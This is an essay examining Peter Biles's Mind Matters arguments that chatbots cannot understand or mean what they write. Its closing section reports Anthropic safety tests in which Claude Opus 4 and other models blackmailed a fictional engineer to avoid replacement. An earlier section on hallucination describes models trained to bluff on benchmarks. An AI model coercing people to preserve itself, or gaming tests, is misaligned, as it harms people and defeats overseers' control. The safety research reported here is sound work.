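# Peter Biles on ChatGPT and large language model chatbots at Mind Matters News

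## Peter Biles, Mind Matters News and the Bradley Center's case against machine understanding

Peter Biles is a novelist, essayist and composition teacher from Oklahoma who writes about technology and culture for Mind Matters News, a website on natural and artificial intelligence. He often writes about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the chatbots that followed it. These chatbots let people converse with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer requests. Biles argues that such a program cannot understand or mean what it writes, that its errors show this, and that students who let it write for them lose the ability to think. He is not a computer scientist, and for the technical side of the claim about understanding he relies on Robert J. Marks, the electrical engineer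 who directs the Bradley Center, which publishes the site.

Fiction is central to his own work. His author page at Plough, a magazine where he was an editorial intern in the summer of 2019, lists three books: *Hillbilly Hymn*, *Keep* and *Through the Eye of Old Man Kyle*. According to his page at Salvo, another magazine he writes for, he graduated from Wheaton College, Illinois, in 2019 and later took an MFA in creative writing at Seattle Pacific University. The biography under his essay *Literature and Personal Consciousness*, which Salvo published in March 2023 and Mind Matters reprinted, describes him as a writer and editor at the Discovery Institute and an assistant professor of composition at East Central University and Seminole State College. Much of his later writing on student essays draws on his teaching.

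AI is one of several things that worry him. The articles on his Mind Matters author page from late 2025 to mid-2026 include pieces on smartphones, college closures, the decline of long nonfiction, the water that data centers use, and graduating students who booed AI. In July 2024 he discussed artificial general intelligence, religion and social media on the For Humanity podcast. The site's notice, *Biles Appears on AI Risk Podcast* (2024), raised the question of how people can "retain the perennial truths of human exceptionalism".

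### The site, the center and the institute

Mind Matters' position is human exceptionalism, the view that humans differ in kind from animals and machines. Its publisher, the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, calls this view an "enduring truth" in its mission statement. Marks, a professor at Baylor University, directs the center, and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary edits the site's written articles, according to Mind Matters' *About* page. The center dates from 2018 and is named after the engineer Walter Bradley. Marks told AI and Faith that the site gets a couple of million hits a year.

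The center reached its conclusion before ChatGPT existed. In a briefing paper from its founding year, the Walter Bradley Center (2018) sided firmly with humans "forever remaining exceptional in the face of machines". That doesn't make its arguments bad, but it does make the site an unlikely place to find the strongest case for machine understanding.

The Bradley Center is a program of the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that life and nature show the work of a designing intelligence. Scientists overwhelmingly reject intelligent design as pseudoscience. Biles is a writer and editor at the institute's Center for Science and Culture, whose mission, according to the institute, is to spread the understanding that humans and nature result from design "rather than a blind and undirected process".

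The two programs share a philosophy, which the Discovery Institute states as "Mind, not matter, is the source and crown of creation." A machine that could think because of how someone had arranged its matter would be hard to reconcile with that view. The programs also share material. In September 2026 the institute's intelligent design podcast carried a Mind Matters episode, ID The Future's *Angus Menuge* (2026), in which Marks and a co-host interviewed a philosopher about powers of the soul, such as insight and free will, that he thinks material machines cannot replicate.

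### How a large language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the program takes real text, assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and compares that forecast with the token that actually came next. A correction procedure then adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments record patterns in the text, from punctuation to styles of argument. In Mind Matters' *What Chatbots Have Achieved, and What They Haven’t — and Can’t*, Brendan Dixon, a software architect and Bradley Center fellow, gives a simple example in which words become lists of numbers, and subtracting "male" from "king" and adding "female" gives "queen". After this training, developers usually train the model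 further on human ratings of its answers or on tasks with checkable results.

When somebody types a request, the trained model computes probabilities for the next token, picks one (usually with a little randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the process. It has no access to its training documents while doing this. It can reproduce some famous passages word for word from its weights, but it can look things up only if the product gives it a search tool, in which case the retrieved text is added to the request. Biles was therefore wrong about the mechanism when he wrote in his 2023 essay that ChatGPT is "pulling from a preexistent database". The error does not undermine his main point, since a program could predict tokens and still understand nothing.

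### From the halting problem to the human mind

The essay quotes *Non-Computable You* (Marks, 2022), a book published five months before ChatGPT was released. The book's argument starts from the word "algorithm", which means a step-by-step set of instructions, such as a cake recipe. Computers can only run algorithms. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. Given enough time, it can carry out any algorithm that a supercomputer can. Today's AI therefore can't do any task that a Turing machine can't, even with faster chips.

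Turing also proved that such tasks exist. His example is the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. This is often easy, as with a program that only prints "Hello World" and then stops. Marks gives a harder example, a program that goes through the even numbers from four upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes (10 is 3 + 7, 100 is 3 + 97), and stops only if it finds one that is not. Whether it ever stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is such a sum. When Marks wrote, people had checked up to about four billion billion without finding an exception, but this does not prove the conjecture, because the next number might be one.

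A program can inspect the code of some programs and determine whether they will stop, but no program can do this for all of them. If a perfect halting checker existed, someone could use it to build a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program, use the checker to determine whether that program would stop when fed its own text, and then do the opposite. It would run forever if the checker's answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs forever". When the contrary program is fed its own text, whatever the checker answers is false, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

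This mathematics is solid, but the next step is questionable. Marks took it quickly in a radio interview whose transcript Mind Matters (2022) published. He reasoned that if there are things a computer can't compute, we should ask whether humans do anything non-computable. He answered that they do, and listed love, empathy and compassion, and more importantly understanding, sentience and creativity. In the book he supports this step with the example of a lemon. You can describe its taste to a man born without taste or smell, but you can't give him the experience, and Marks argues that likewise nobody can write software that has it. He concludes that experience is non-algorithmic and that no computer will ever possess it.

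Turing's theorem does not support this, because it shows only that no algorithm solves the halting problem in general, not that people can. Nobody can tell at a glance whether an arbitrary program stops, and neither mathematicians nor their computers had settled Goldbach's conjecture. To show that the mind is not algorithmic, Marks would need a separate proof that people do something no algorithm could. Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that no such proof has been generally accepted, as the halting proof has. He was writing the "yes" half of a debate book, but this is a claim about the state of the field, and a single accepted proof would refute it.

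Marks's lemon example is also about experience rather than computability. A problem is non-computable in Turing's sense if it has right answers that no procedure can reliably produce, and a taste is not an answer to a problem. A computer simulation of a storm produces no actual rain, but we don't conclude from this that weather is non-computable. Marks may well be right that software tastes nothing, but to show this he needs a theory of consciousness, which the halting problem doesn't provide. Nor does the example limit what a machine can write. Marks himself allows that software may one day impersonate human traits without experiencing them, so for all he has shown, a program with no inner life could write every sentence that a conscious author would.

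### The Chinese room

On understanding, Marks uses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In Marks's version, Searle sits in a room full of file cabinets, and questions in Chinese arrive through a slot. He knows no Chinese, but he searches the cabinets for a card with the same characters on it, copies out the reply written there and passes it back. To someone outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, though Searle doesn't. Marks called Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy*, a "humongous Chinese room" with something like Wikipedia in its cabinets.

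Cards with ready-made answers describe an LLM poorly, and so does Biles's "database". Searle's original 1980 version is better because the man follows a rulebook for manipulating symbols. His argument still holds if the man instead uses a language model's weights and does the arithmetic by hand, since he would produce good Chinese without knowing a word of it.

Searle's critics answered that the man is only one component, like a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle replied that if the man memorised the rules and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics responded that he would then be running a second system whose knowledge he can't access. This blocks the inference from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands",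 but it gives no positive reason to think that the system does understand, and people tend to keep the view they started with.

### The Lovelace test and the 3-SAT algorithm

Creativity is easier to test because it produces things people can examine. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the computing machine of her day had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing answered that machines often surprised him. Marks thinks surprise is too low a standard and prefers the Lovelace test, proposed by the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues. Under this test, software is creative if it does something that neither its programmer nor another expert in the code can explain.

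Marks applies the test to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move its makers had not foreseen. He says AlphaGo fails because it only played Go, as it was trained to do. He is as strict with his own work. He and a colleague once set a program to find rules that would keep a swarm of simulated prey, called "dweebs", alive as long as possible. The program found a strategy of self-sacrifice, in which one dweeb led the predators in circles while the rest huddled in a corner. Nobody had written that strategy into the code, but Marks denies that it was creative, since the program had searched for strategies as instructed. He would have passed the program if the dweebs had started killing predators, which the code gave them no means of doing.

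But these verdicts apply a different standard from Bringsjord's. Bringsjord asks whether experts can explain the result, whereas Marks asks whether the result falls within what people built the program to do. The difference hardly mattered for dweebs, but it matters a good deal for a language model, because no engineer can tell from its billions of weights why it took one line of thought over another.

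A result from October 2026 makes the question concrete. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true-or-false values to *n* variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A or B or not C", and there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Complexity theorists had long assumed that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with *n*, and many other results depended on this assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reported that it had been disproved. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. For example, an exponent that grew like the square root of *n* would be only 100 when *n* is 10,000. An internal version of the company's model Claude found the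 core algorithm on October 16, in 14 million tokens of output and with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the proof has been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Marks wrote in 2022 that creativity means rejecting consensus, while AI can only interpolate inside a fence of algorithms and data and will "never generate a new creative flash of genius". The result counts against this, because the hypothesis was about as good an example of a fence as computer science had. It also counts against the input part of a claim on Mind Matters by John West, a vice president of the institute, that AI "will always require human input and control".

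A defender of Marks could give several answers. One, already in the book, is that all mathematical proofs are algorithmic, so finding one is something a machine can be expected to do. This concedes too much, because Marks's examples of creative flashes include the mathematicians Gauss and Weil, and he says that humans create new algorithms by non-algorithmic means while algorithms "cannot be creative". If finding a major algorithm takes no creativity, Gauss can't be one of his examples. A second answer, also given about AlphaGo, is that the model did what its makers trained it to do. This survives only because nothing could count against it, since whatever a trained model produces is something its training made possible. Dixon offers a third, that LLMs make new connections by random accident and people keep the ones they like. Randomness surely played a part, but chance alone does not yield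 a valid proof, and no person was picking out the good steps while the model worked.

Marks also attributed any understanding a program displays to its human programmer. That view is hard to defend for a paper posted online with the label "Human understanding: some parts".

The remaining reply is that creativity requires conscious insight and that Claude had none. No theorem can refute this, and it is probably the reply Marks should give. IEEE SMC's *Robert Marks* (2026), a page from the engineering society's January material, reports that he still holds that AI will never possess emotions, creativity or understanding. But this reply reduces creativity to the question of consciousness, so it is no longer a separate brick wall, as Marks likes to call these limits. Biles, who cares more about poems than proofs, had started from consciousness.

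## 2022 and 2023: why Biles says a chatbot cannot mean what it writes

Biles wrote about ChatGPT within weeks of its release. His Mind Matters article *What is Art Without the Human Mind?* (2022) appeared that December and deals mostly with image generators. He grants that their pictures are detailed and accurate, but feels that "something important is missing". He quotes the artist Peter Mohrbacher, who thinks the missing element is narrative, because people who buy a picture want to know the thought behind it. Mohrbacher did not oppose the tools, and was trying out the generator Midjourney for polishing finished paintings. On text, Biles quotes a tweet by Susannah Black Roberts, an editor at Plough, who told readers that if AI writing feels as if it is communicating with them, they are reading badly.

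Biles concludes that anyone who thinks AI can match human art must assume that people are little different from machines. That doesn't follow, since chess programs beat every human champion and nobody infers that the champions were programs. Black Roberts's remark is a better starting point because it locates the problem in the relation between writer and reader, however good the words are. But if liking a machine's poem only proves you a bad reader, no reader's reaction can count against the view.

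### Sean Thomas and Josef Pieper

Biles soon had a blunter opponent in Sean Thomas, a journalist and thriller writer, who told his fellow writers in the Spectator article *AI is the end of writing* that they were finished. Thomas argued that all writing is an algorithm for imparting information in words. Nursery rhymes follow rules of metre and rhyme, and thrillers follow rules about when to disclose a secret. Even the Victorian poet Gerard Manley Hopkins combined strict Welsh sound patterns with informal rules of his own, such as avoiding cliché. Computers are good at rules, so Thomas expected them to take over academic essays first, then journalism and genre fiction, and eventually to write something like *Ulysses*, only better. He thought memoir and travel writing might survive, since computers can't go to war, and he imagined a small market for human writing, valued like rough handmade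 pottery.

Biles replied in *Will ChatGPT Replace Human Writers?*, from January 2023. The article is attributed to him because his signed Salvo essay repeats its central passage almost word for word, and because its writer mentions having just published a novel and a story collection. He admits that Thomas put a knot in his stomach, but finds the view "a bit reductionistic".

His answer comes from Josef Pieper, a twentieth-century German Catholic philosopher. In *Abuse of Language, Abuse of Power*, Pieper gives language two purposes: words name something real, and they name it for someone. His targets were the sophists, the teachers of rhetoric in ancient Athens who, as VoegelinView's *The Misuse and Abuse of Words* recounts, professed to be able to win any argument. A speaker with no interest in reality, Pieper wrote, can "give fine speeches" but is "incapable of dialogue". Applied to ChatGPT,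 the argument runs as follows:

1. Conversation requires an interest in the truth and in the hearer.
2. A chatbot has no interest in either.
3. So a chatbot can produce sentences, but it can't converse.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about the premises. Pieper supports premise 1 less firmly than Biles suggests. Catholic News Agency's *Truth or Consequences*, a review of the book, quotes him on the speaker who "in full awareness employs words yet explicitly disregards reality" and has an ulterior motive. This is a moral charge against someone who could have told the truth. Biles takes ChatGPT to have no awareness or motives, so it can't be guilty of this, and he contradicts his own account when he later asks whether ChatGPT is "technological sophistry". The charge fits people who use a chatbot to manipulate others, and Biles comes close to saying this when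 he notes that programmers can bias its answers.

He could reply that if a sophist can't converse because he doesn't care about the truth, a thing that is unable to care is even less capable of conversation. That seems fair for conversation in Pieper's full sense, but words can still inform people without it. A talking thermometer has no interest in the temperature or in you, yet you learn something true about the weather from it. Biles partly concedes this when he says a chatbot might "sloppily fulfill" the naming purpose, though according to VoegelinView, Pieper held that neither purpose exists without the other.

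Premise 2 depends on what "interest" means. If it means felt concern, the premise is only as strong as the case against machine consciousness. If it means a tendency to fit one's words to the facts and to the reader, chatbots have some interest, because their training rewards helpful and correct answers. That training can also reward flattery, a problem Pieper would have recognised.

None of this rebuts Thomas's forecast, though. Thomas was predicting what machines would write and what publishers would buy, and a chatbot with no interest in the truth could still put thriller writers out of work. Biles's point is closer to the one about pottery, that people may want some writing because a person made it.

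### What the Salvo essay adds

*Literature and Personal Consciousness*, a fuller version, appeared two months later. Salvo first published it as *ChatGPT versus the Human Voice in Literature*. Biles keeps the passage on Pieper and makes the much stronger claim that ChatGPT "fails and will always fail to tell a story" because it isn't a person.

Biles draws here on Christina Bieber Lake, an English professor at Wheaton College, where he studied. She argues that computers may "write" stories but can't intend them, because they lack first-person consciousness. In her view, a story always needs an "I" and a "you" who attend to something together. She adds that the programmer's parameters limit whatever meaning a computer's story has. That claim fits older story generators, which used handwritten templates, better than it fits ChatGPT, whose engineers never wrote its plots. Her point about intention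 doesn't depend on the claim about parameters.

Biles also quotes Marks's definition of intelligence, which requires understanding, creativity and the ability to recognise humor, symbolism and ambiguity. Some of these are easy to test by asking a chatbot to explain a joke or give two readings of an ambiguous sentence, and current models do both well. But if understanding must be conscious, these tests can't detect it, and an unconscious machine can't meet Marks's definition, however well it does on the rest.

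Finally, Biles draws on *Artistic Intent*, a 2008 blog post about authorial intent by the writer Robin Phillips. Phillips argues that words like "witty", "insightful" and "overdone" presuppose a creative intelligence, so they would be meaningless if a critic applied them to a computer's poem. Phillips also imagines two identical pieces of wood, one that a woodworker cut to fit a joint in a wall and one that an artist made for a museum, and argues that only the museum piece can be innovative or vulgar.

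Phillips was answering the critic Monroe Beardsley. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1954) had called the author's intention "neither available nor desirable" as a standard of judgment. Beardsley's evidence included misprints, which can be funny although nobody meant them, and a poem that a computer produced at random. Phillips concedes this narrow point: "A sentence can have a meaning even though no meaning was intended." But he denies that critics should attend to that kind of meaning alone. Biles leaves out the concession. Phillips's argument gives him grounds for saying that a chatbot's poem is not a work of art in the full sense, but not for saying that it means nothing.

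### Consciousness, understanding and literary meaning

Biles moves freely between saying that chatbots are not conscious, that they do not understand, and that their texts have no literary meaning. He uses "understanding" to mean a conscious grasp of meaning, so by that definition a chatbot that isn't conscious cannot understand. The claim about literary meaning needs a separate argument, because literary meaning belongs to texts, and even a text written by a person isn't conscious.

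Many people who don't believe in immaterial souls share his doubts about AI consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* lists the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle and the linguist Emily Bender among those who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. But a definitive answer isn't possible yet, according to *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, because researchers don't agree on which minimal conditions would be sufficient for consciousness. Biles may well be right about the ChatGPT of 2023, but his claim that this will never change rests on Marks's non-computability argument, which can't support it.

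Researchers can look inside a model for evidence about whether it understands. Its weights hold more structure than Biles suggests when he mistakenly pictures it as a database. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic followed Claude 3.5 Haiku's features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, to trace how it reached particular answers.

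In one experiment on rhyme, the researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and had it write the next one. Before the model wrote any of that line, a feature for "rabbit" was already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". In another experiment, they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found some of the same features for smallness and for opposites active in all three languages. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

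The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and Anthropic was studying its own product. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only retrieves and approximates. It represented smallness in a form not tied to any one language's word for it, and it chose the ending of a line before writing the line. One could call the representation a thin kind of meaning and the advance choice a thin kind of intention. Searle would answer that features are just more symbols in the Chinese room, and Bieber Lake that nothing intends without first-person consciousness. Experiments of this kind can't refute either of them, but they can refute the idea that only surface patterns of words lie behind a chatbot's sentences.

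*Texts Without Authors*, a philosophy paper, is the most useful test of Biles's argument as it applies to literary meaning, because it grants his premise that language models have no intentions. It compares six theories of what determines the meaning of a literary work. Four appeal at some point to what an actual author intended, so they are little help with a text that has no author. In the fifth, the conventions of the language determine the meaning. In the sixth, which the paper favors, the meaning is whatever an informed audience would most reasonably suppose an ideal author to have meant by the text.

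The paper argues for the ideal author over linguistic conventions because conventions don't explain how a work can comment on itself. Its example is *Death of an Author*, a novella that Stephen Marche made almost entirely with models like ChatGPT. On the surface it is a detective story in which a critic investigates the murder of a celebrated novelist and gets entangled with a language-model company, but readers can reasonably take it to be about humans and AI, and about its own making.

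A follower of Biles could reasonably reply that the theory still needs a person, a curator who presents the text to an audience. If the wind arranged some rocks to spell out a verse of Shakespeare, they would become a literary text only when an artist photographed them and showed them as one. Marche decided what to ask for and what to keep, and he presumably wanted a book about AI, so perhaps the meaning is his. A story that someone gets from ChatGPT with a one-line request and reads alone would be a clearer test, because the theory would have less human curation to rely on. But Biles's argument depends on one of the author-based theories being true, and he never argues against the alternatives.

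### When readers don't know who wrote it

His first complaint, that one can feel something missing, can be tested. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports an experiment in which readers compared pairs of excerpts in the style of well-known authors, one written by a person and one by a chatbot, without knowing which was which. Of the readers, 28 had trained in a master of fine arts (MFA) program, as Biles has, and 516 were college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

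When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, the MFA readers preferred the human excerpts by odds of about six to one for fidelity to the author's style and eight to one for quality. The general readers had no clear preference on style and favored the AI on quality by odds of 1.82 to one. They also hardly agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA readers.

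So far this fits Black Roberts's remark rather well, since the trained readers noticed something the others missed. But the researchers then trained a model further on an author's books, and the MFA readers came to prefer the machine's excerpts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with 21 writers after they learned that AI had produced the text they preferred. Some questioned their own criteria for good writing, others appealed to the difference between how people and machines write, and many no longer trusted themselves to tell human writing from machine writing.

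A 2026 Villanova University study used whole stories. The researchers took three stories by human authors, had AI generate a version of each, and tested them on 1,682 readers, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). The readers couldn't tell which were which, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). They found the AI stories more engaging but placed more value on work they believed a person had written, as CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) reports. The study used only three pairs of stories, and the AI started from stories people had already invented, so this is better evidence about AI's ability to tell a story than its ability to think one up.

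Results like these are strong evidence against the idea that a machine's story will feel empty to a reader who doesn't know a machine wrote it. But they have no bearing on the claim that nobody is speaking to that reader. Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet whose argument Longreads excerpts, considers inner experience the ultimate source of authentic poetry, and a poem could have that source even if no reader could detect it. The Villanova readers' preference for work they believed to be human gives Biles some support here, because it suggests that they too cared whether a person was behind the story.

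### Autumn 2023: consciousness, longing and religion

In October 2023 Biles returned to the subject of consciousness in *So AI is “Slightly Conscious” Now?*, which contains several errors. He writes that "Jason Lemoine", a former Google employee, claimed that the company's AI was sentient. The engineer who said this about Google's LaMDA 2 in June 2022 was Blake Lemoine, the name given in Boston Review and in Biles's own earlier Salvo essay.

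He also reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, claimed "in a Tweet this week" that large neural networks "are slightly conscious". Sutskever had posted the tweet twenty months earlier, on February 9, 2022, a date Mind Matters gave at the time in *Can AI Really Be “Slightly Conscious”?* (2022). Biles also leaves out the tweet's opening hedge, "it may be that", which Al-Sibai quotes in *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious*.

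Biles calls the idea that AI could ever become "intelligent" a minority view, then discusses consciousness as if it were the same as intelligence. AI researchers are less skeptical about conscious AI than he implies. *AI and Consciousness* reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. They may be wrong, and several researchers attacked Sutskever's tweet when it appeared.

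The article presents the dispute as a choice between two worldviews, one in which humans are computational and one in which they are "embodied souls". This omits the position of Searle and Seth, who doubt that computation is enough for a mind and don't appeal to souls. Biles quotes the philosopher Angus Menuge, who points out that scientists looking for the brain activity behind pain must already know from introspection that pain exists. He is right, but materialists also believe in pain. His point shows that first-person experience is indispensable evidence, but it doesn't settle what kinds of things can have such experience.

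A month earlier, in *Another Non-Computable Trait* (2023), Biles had added spiritual longing to Marks's list of things no programmer can put into a computer. He took the idea from the scientist Eric Hedin, who was drawing on C. S. Lewis. The argument is that hunger suggests we were meant for food, so a longing that nothing material satisfies suggests we were meant for something beyond the material. This is an argument for the transcendent, and it isn't about computation. A chatbot can write a passable prayer, and whether it longs for anything is again a question about consciousness.

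*AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023), also from September, is more persuasive. Biles follows the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who compared AI developers to priests, saying they prophesy doom while promising to defeat death by uploading minds to the cloud. He sides with Wesley J. Smith, another Mind Matters contributor, who thinks Christianity and transhumanism contradict each other because Christians hope for eternal life from God and transhumanists expect to achieve it themselves. Readers can see the resemblance without sharing the theology. In *AI and Religion* (2026), Prohl, a religious studies scholar at Heidelberg, finds structures typical of religions in talk about AI, and cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a "magical intelligence in the sky". We can learn something about the forecasters from this resemblance, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are wrong.

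Biles ends the article by suggesting that AI's greatest threat may be "our own over-reliance on it" rather than its sophistication. His warning doesn't depend on a theory of the soul, and it would apply even to a machine that understood nothing. But sophistication can lead to over-reliance, since people rely most on a tool that usually works.

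## 2023 to 2026: chatbot errors, and chatbots as advisers and companions

In 2023 chatbots still made elementary mistakes, and Biles took them as evidence of what kind of thing a chatbot is. His *Google + AI Feature = Chaos* (2023) discusses Google SGE, an experimental feature that put AI-generated answers into search results. After someone complained that it denied that any African country begins with K, Maggie Harrison, a journalist at the technology site Futurism, tried similar questions. When she asked for North American countries starting with M, it listed Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis, El Salvador, Greenland, the United States and the District of Columbia. It did better on Asia, but wrongly included Nepal.

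Biles ran no tests of his own. He repeated Harrison's inference that the feature was picking up false information from the web and failing to separate fact from fiction. He attributed this to AI's lack of common sense and grasp of context, which he said makes it "faux intelligence". He also warned that AI search might prove a "pipe dream" if Google didn't fix such problems within months. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, has since announced an AI-powered search box, which she called the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years, according to WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* Google's confidence doesn't prove that the answers are right.

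By April 2025 Biles was more worried about publishers who print such mistakes. *AI Slop is Invading the Culture, Replacing Writers* (2025) relays another Futurism report by the same journalist, now writing as Maggie Harrison Dupré. The business site Quartz had been running short AI-generated news articles under the byline "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom". Dupré found that some cited other AI-generated pages as sources and some contained glaring misinformation. Quartz then changed owners and lost all its editorial staff except two editors. Biles concluded that AI "doesn't understand its own word vomit" and threatens writers' livelihoods.

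Biles grants that human reporters also make mistakes and have biases, but he thinks the difference in quality is "as stark as ever". That is hard to maintain for fiction after the blind comparisons in which trained readers came to prefer a machine's excerpts. Automated earnings reports are much easier to criticize. Biles adds his own account of visiting a writing festival, where some seventy poets and fiction writers read their work aloud. He says he would much rather listen to storytellers who have "mouths, ears, eyes, and souls". This would be a good reason to go to a reading even if AI never made another mistake. The errors at Quartz mainly show that somebody published articles without checking them.

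A better-known case of the same carelessness came a month later, when a summer supplement distributed with the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer recommended a list of books, more than half of which didn't exist. Fortune (2025) reported that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted he had used AI and hadn't checked the results. An article at Mind Matters blamed "blind trust in AI". The education writer Stephen Downes (2025) asked ChatGPT for a summer reading list and found that every book on it was real. That one request proves little beyond the fact that a chatbot can answer this kind of question without inventing books.

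### From errors to a lack of understanding

A chatbot's error is evidence that it lacks understanding only if something that did understand would be unlikely to make it. People misremember dates and misspell names, and we don't conclude that they understand nothing. Biles needs errors that people rarely make, and the one about Kenya looks like a good candidate, since anyone who can write the word can see which letter it starts with.

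A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A common word may be a single token, so the model has to learn its spelling from other text. Similarly, a fluent English speaker who never learned to read might not be able to name the first letter of "Kenya", yet could know a great deal about the country. The mistake reveals a gap in the model's input and is weak evidence about whether the model understands what Kenya is. Listing the District of Columbia as a country is better evidence for Biles, because that mistake confuses kinds of things, not just letters.

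If chatbots' mistakes about countries in 2023 were evidence against understanding, correct answers to such questions should be evidence for it. Biles can't accept this, because he takes understanding to require consciousness, which no quiz could establish. He would be more consistent if he cited the errors only as a warning to users, not as evidence for his philosophical claim.

Erik Larson, another contributor to Mind Matters, makes a more technical version of the argument. He thinks hallucination is a limit of today's models, and that overcoming it will require a different architecture that handles thoughts and judgments directly, not just the text that expresses them. On this view, better training might reduce the errors but wouldn't remove their cause.

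### Why chatbots guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025), three of them at OpenAI, give the most useful account of that cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors and persist because developers reward guessing.

The first part of the argument concerns the initial training on text. A model can learn spelling from many examples because it follows patterns, but other facts, such as a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little to distinguish the right date from hundreds of plausible wrong ones. The researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20%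 wrong, even if every sentence in the training data is true.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They typically give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, while declining to answer scores zero. The model should therefore always guess, like a student taking a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes. As a result, developers who select models for high scores will favor those that present guesses as facts.

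The researchers propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test would state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from guessing is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should answer "I don't know", which scores zero. With a 90% chance, its expected score is 0.6 points, so it should give its answer.

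OpenAI illustrated the difference with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Their accuracy was similar, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The gap is just as wide if we leave out the questions each model got right. Of its remaining questions, the older o4-mini gave a wrong answer to about 99% and declined the rest, while the small GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about 33% and declined the rest.

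Both are large language models, so the technology alone can't explain why one bluffs about three times as often as the other. Greater knowledge doesn't explain it either, since the model that guessed less also got slightly fewer questions right. How a company trains and tunes its model evidently matters a great deal. Biles's 2023 article attributed Google's errors to what AI in general lacks, which can't explain a difference between two AI models.

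Larson's position still holds in a weaker form, because neither error rate is zero and a model that declines to answer has not learned the fact. A model could also score 0% by refusing every question. But Biles's complaint was that AI can't separate fact from fiction, and the small GPT-5's results count against that. It declined about two-thirds of the questions it failed to get right, and still got nearly as many right as o4-mini. That is hard to do without some internal signal of what it doesn't know, though the signal needn't be conscious, and an error rate, low or high, doesn't prove whether a model is conscious.

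### Claude's blackmail

A month after the article on slop, Biles published *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Can Deceive and Blackmail* (2025), which describes a safety test. Anthropic gave its model a fictional scenario in which another AI system was about to replace it and the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Biles took these details from TechCrunch, along with the finding that the model attempted blackmail 84% of the time when its replacement shared its values. He also drew on Axios's *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), which reported researchers' view that the model could conceal its intentions and act to preserve itself.

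Biles introduces the 84% by saying that the incident "isn't so uncommon", which obscures what the figure measures. It is the rate within a scenario that Anthropic built to leave the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, as Fortune (2025) explained. It doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails people in ordinary use. Biles also omits Anthropic's finding that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when it had any. Other companies' models also resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a later set of simulations with 100 samples per model. The rates were 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

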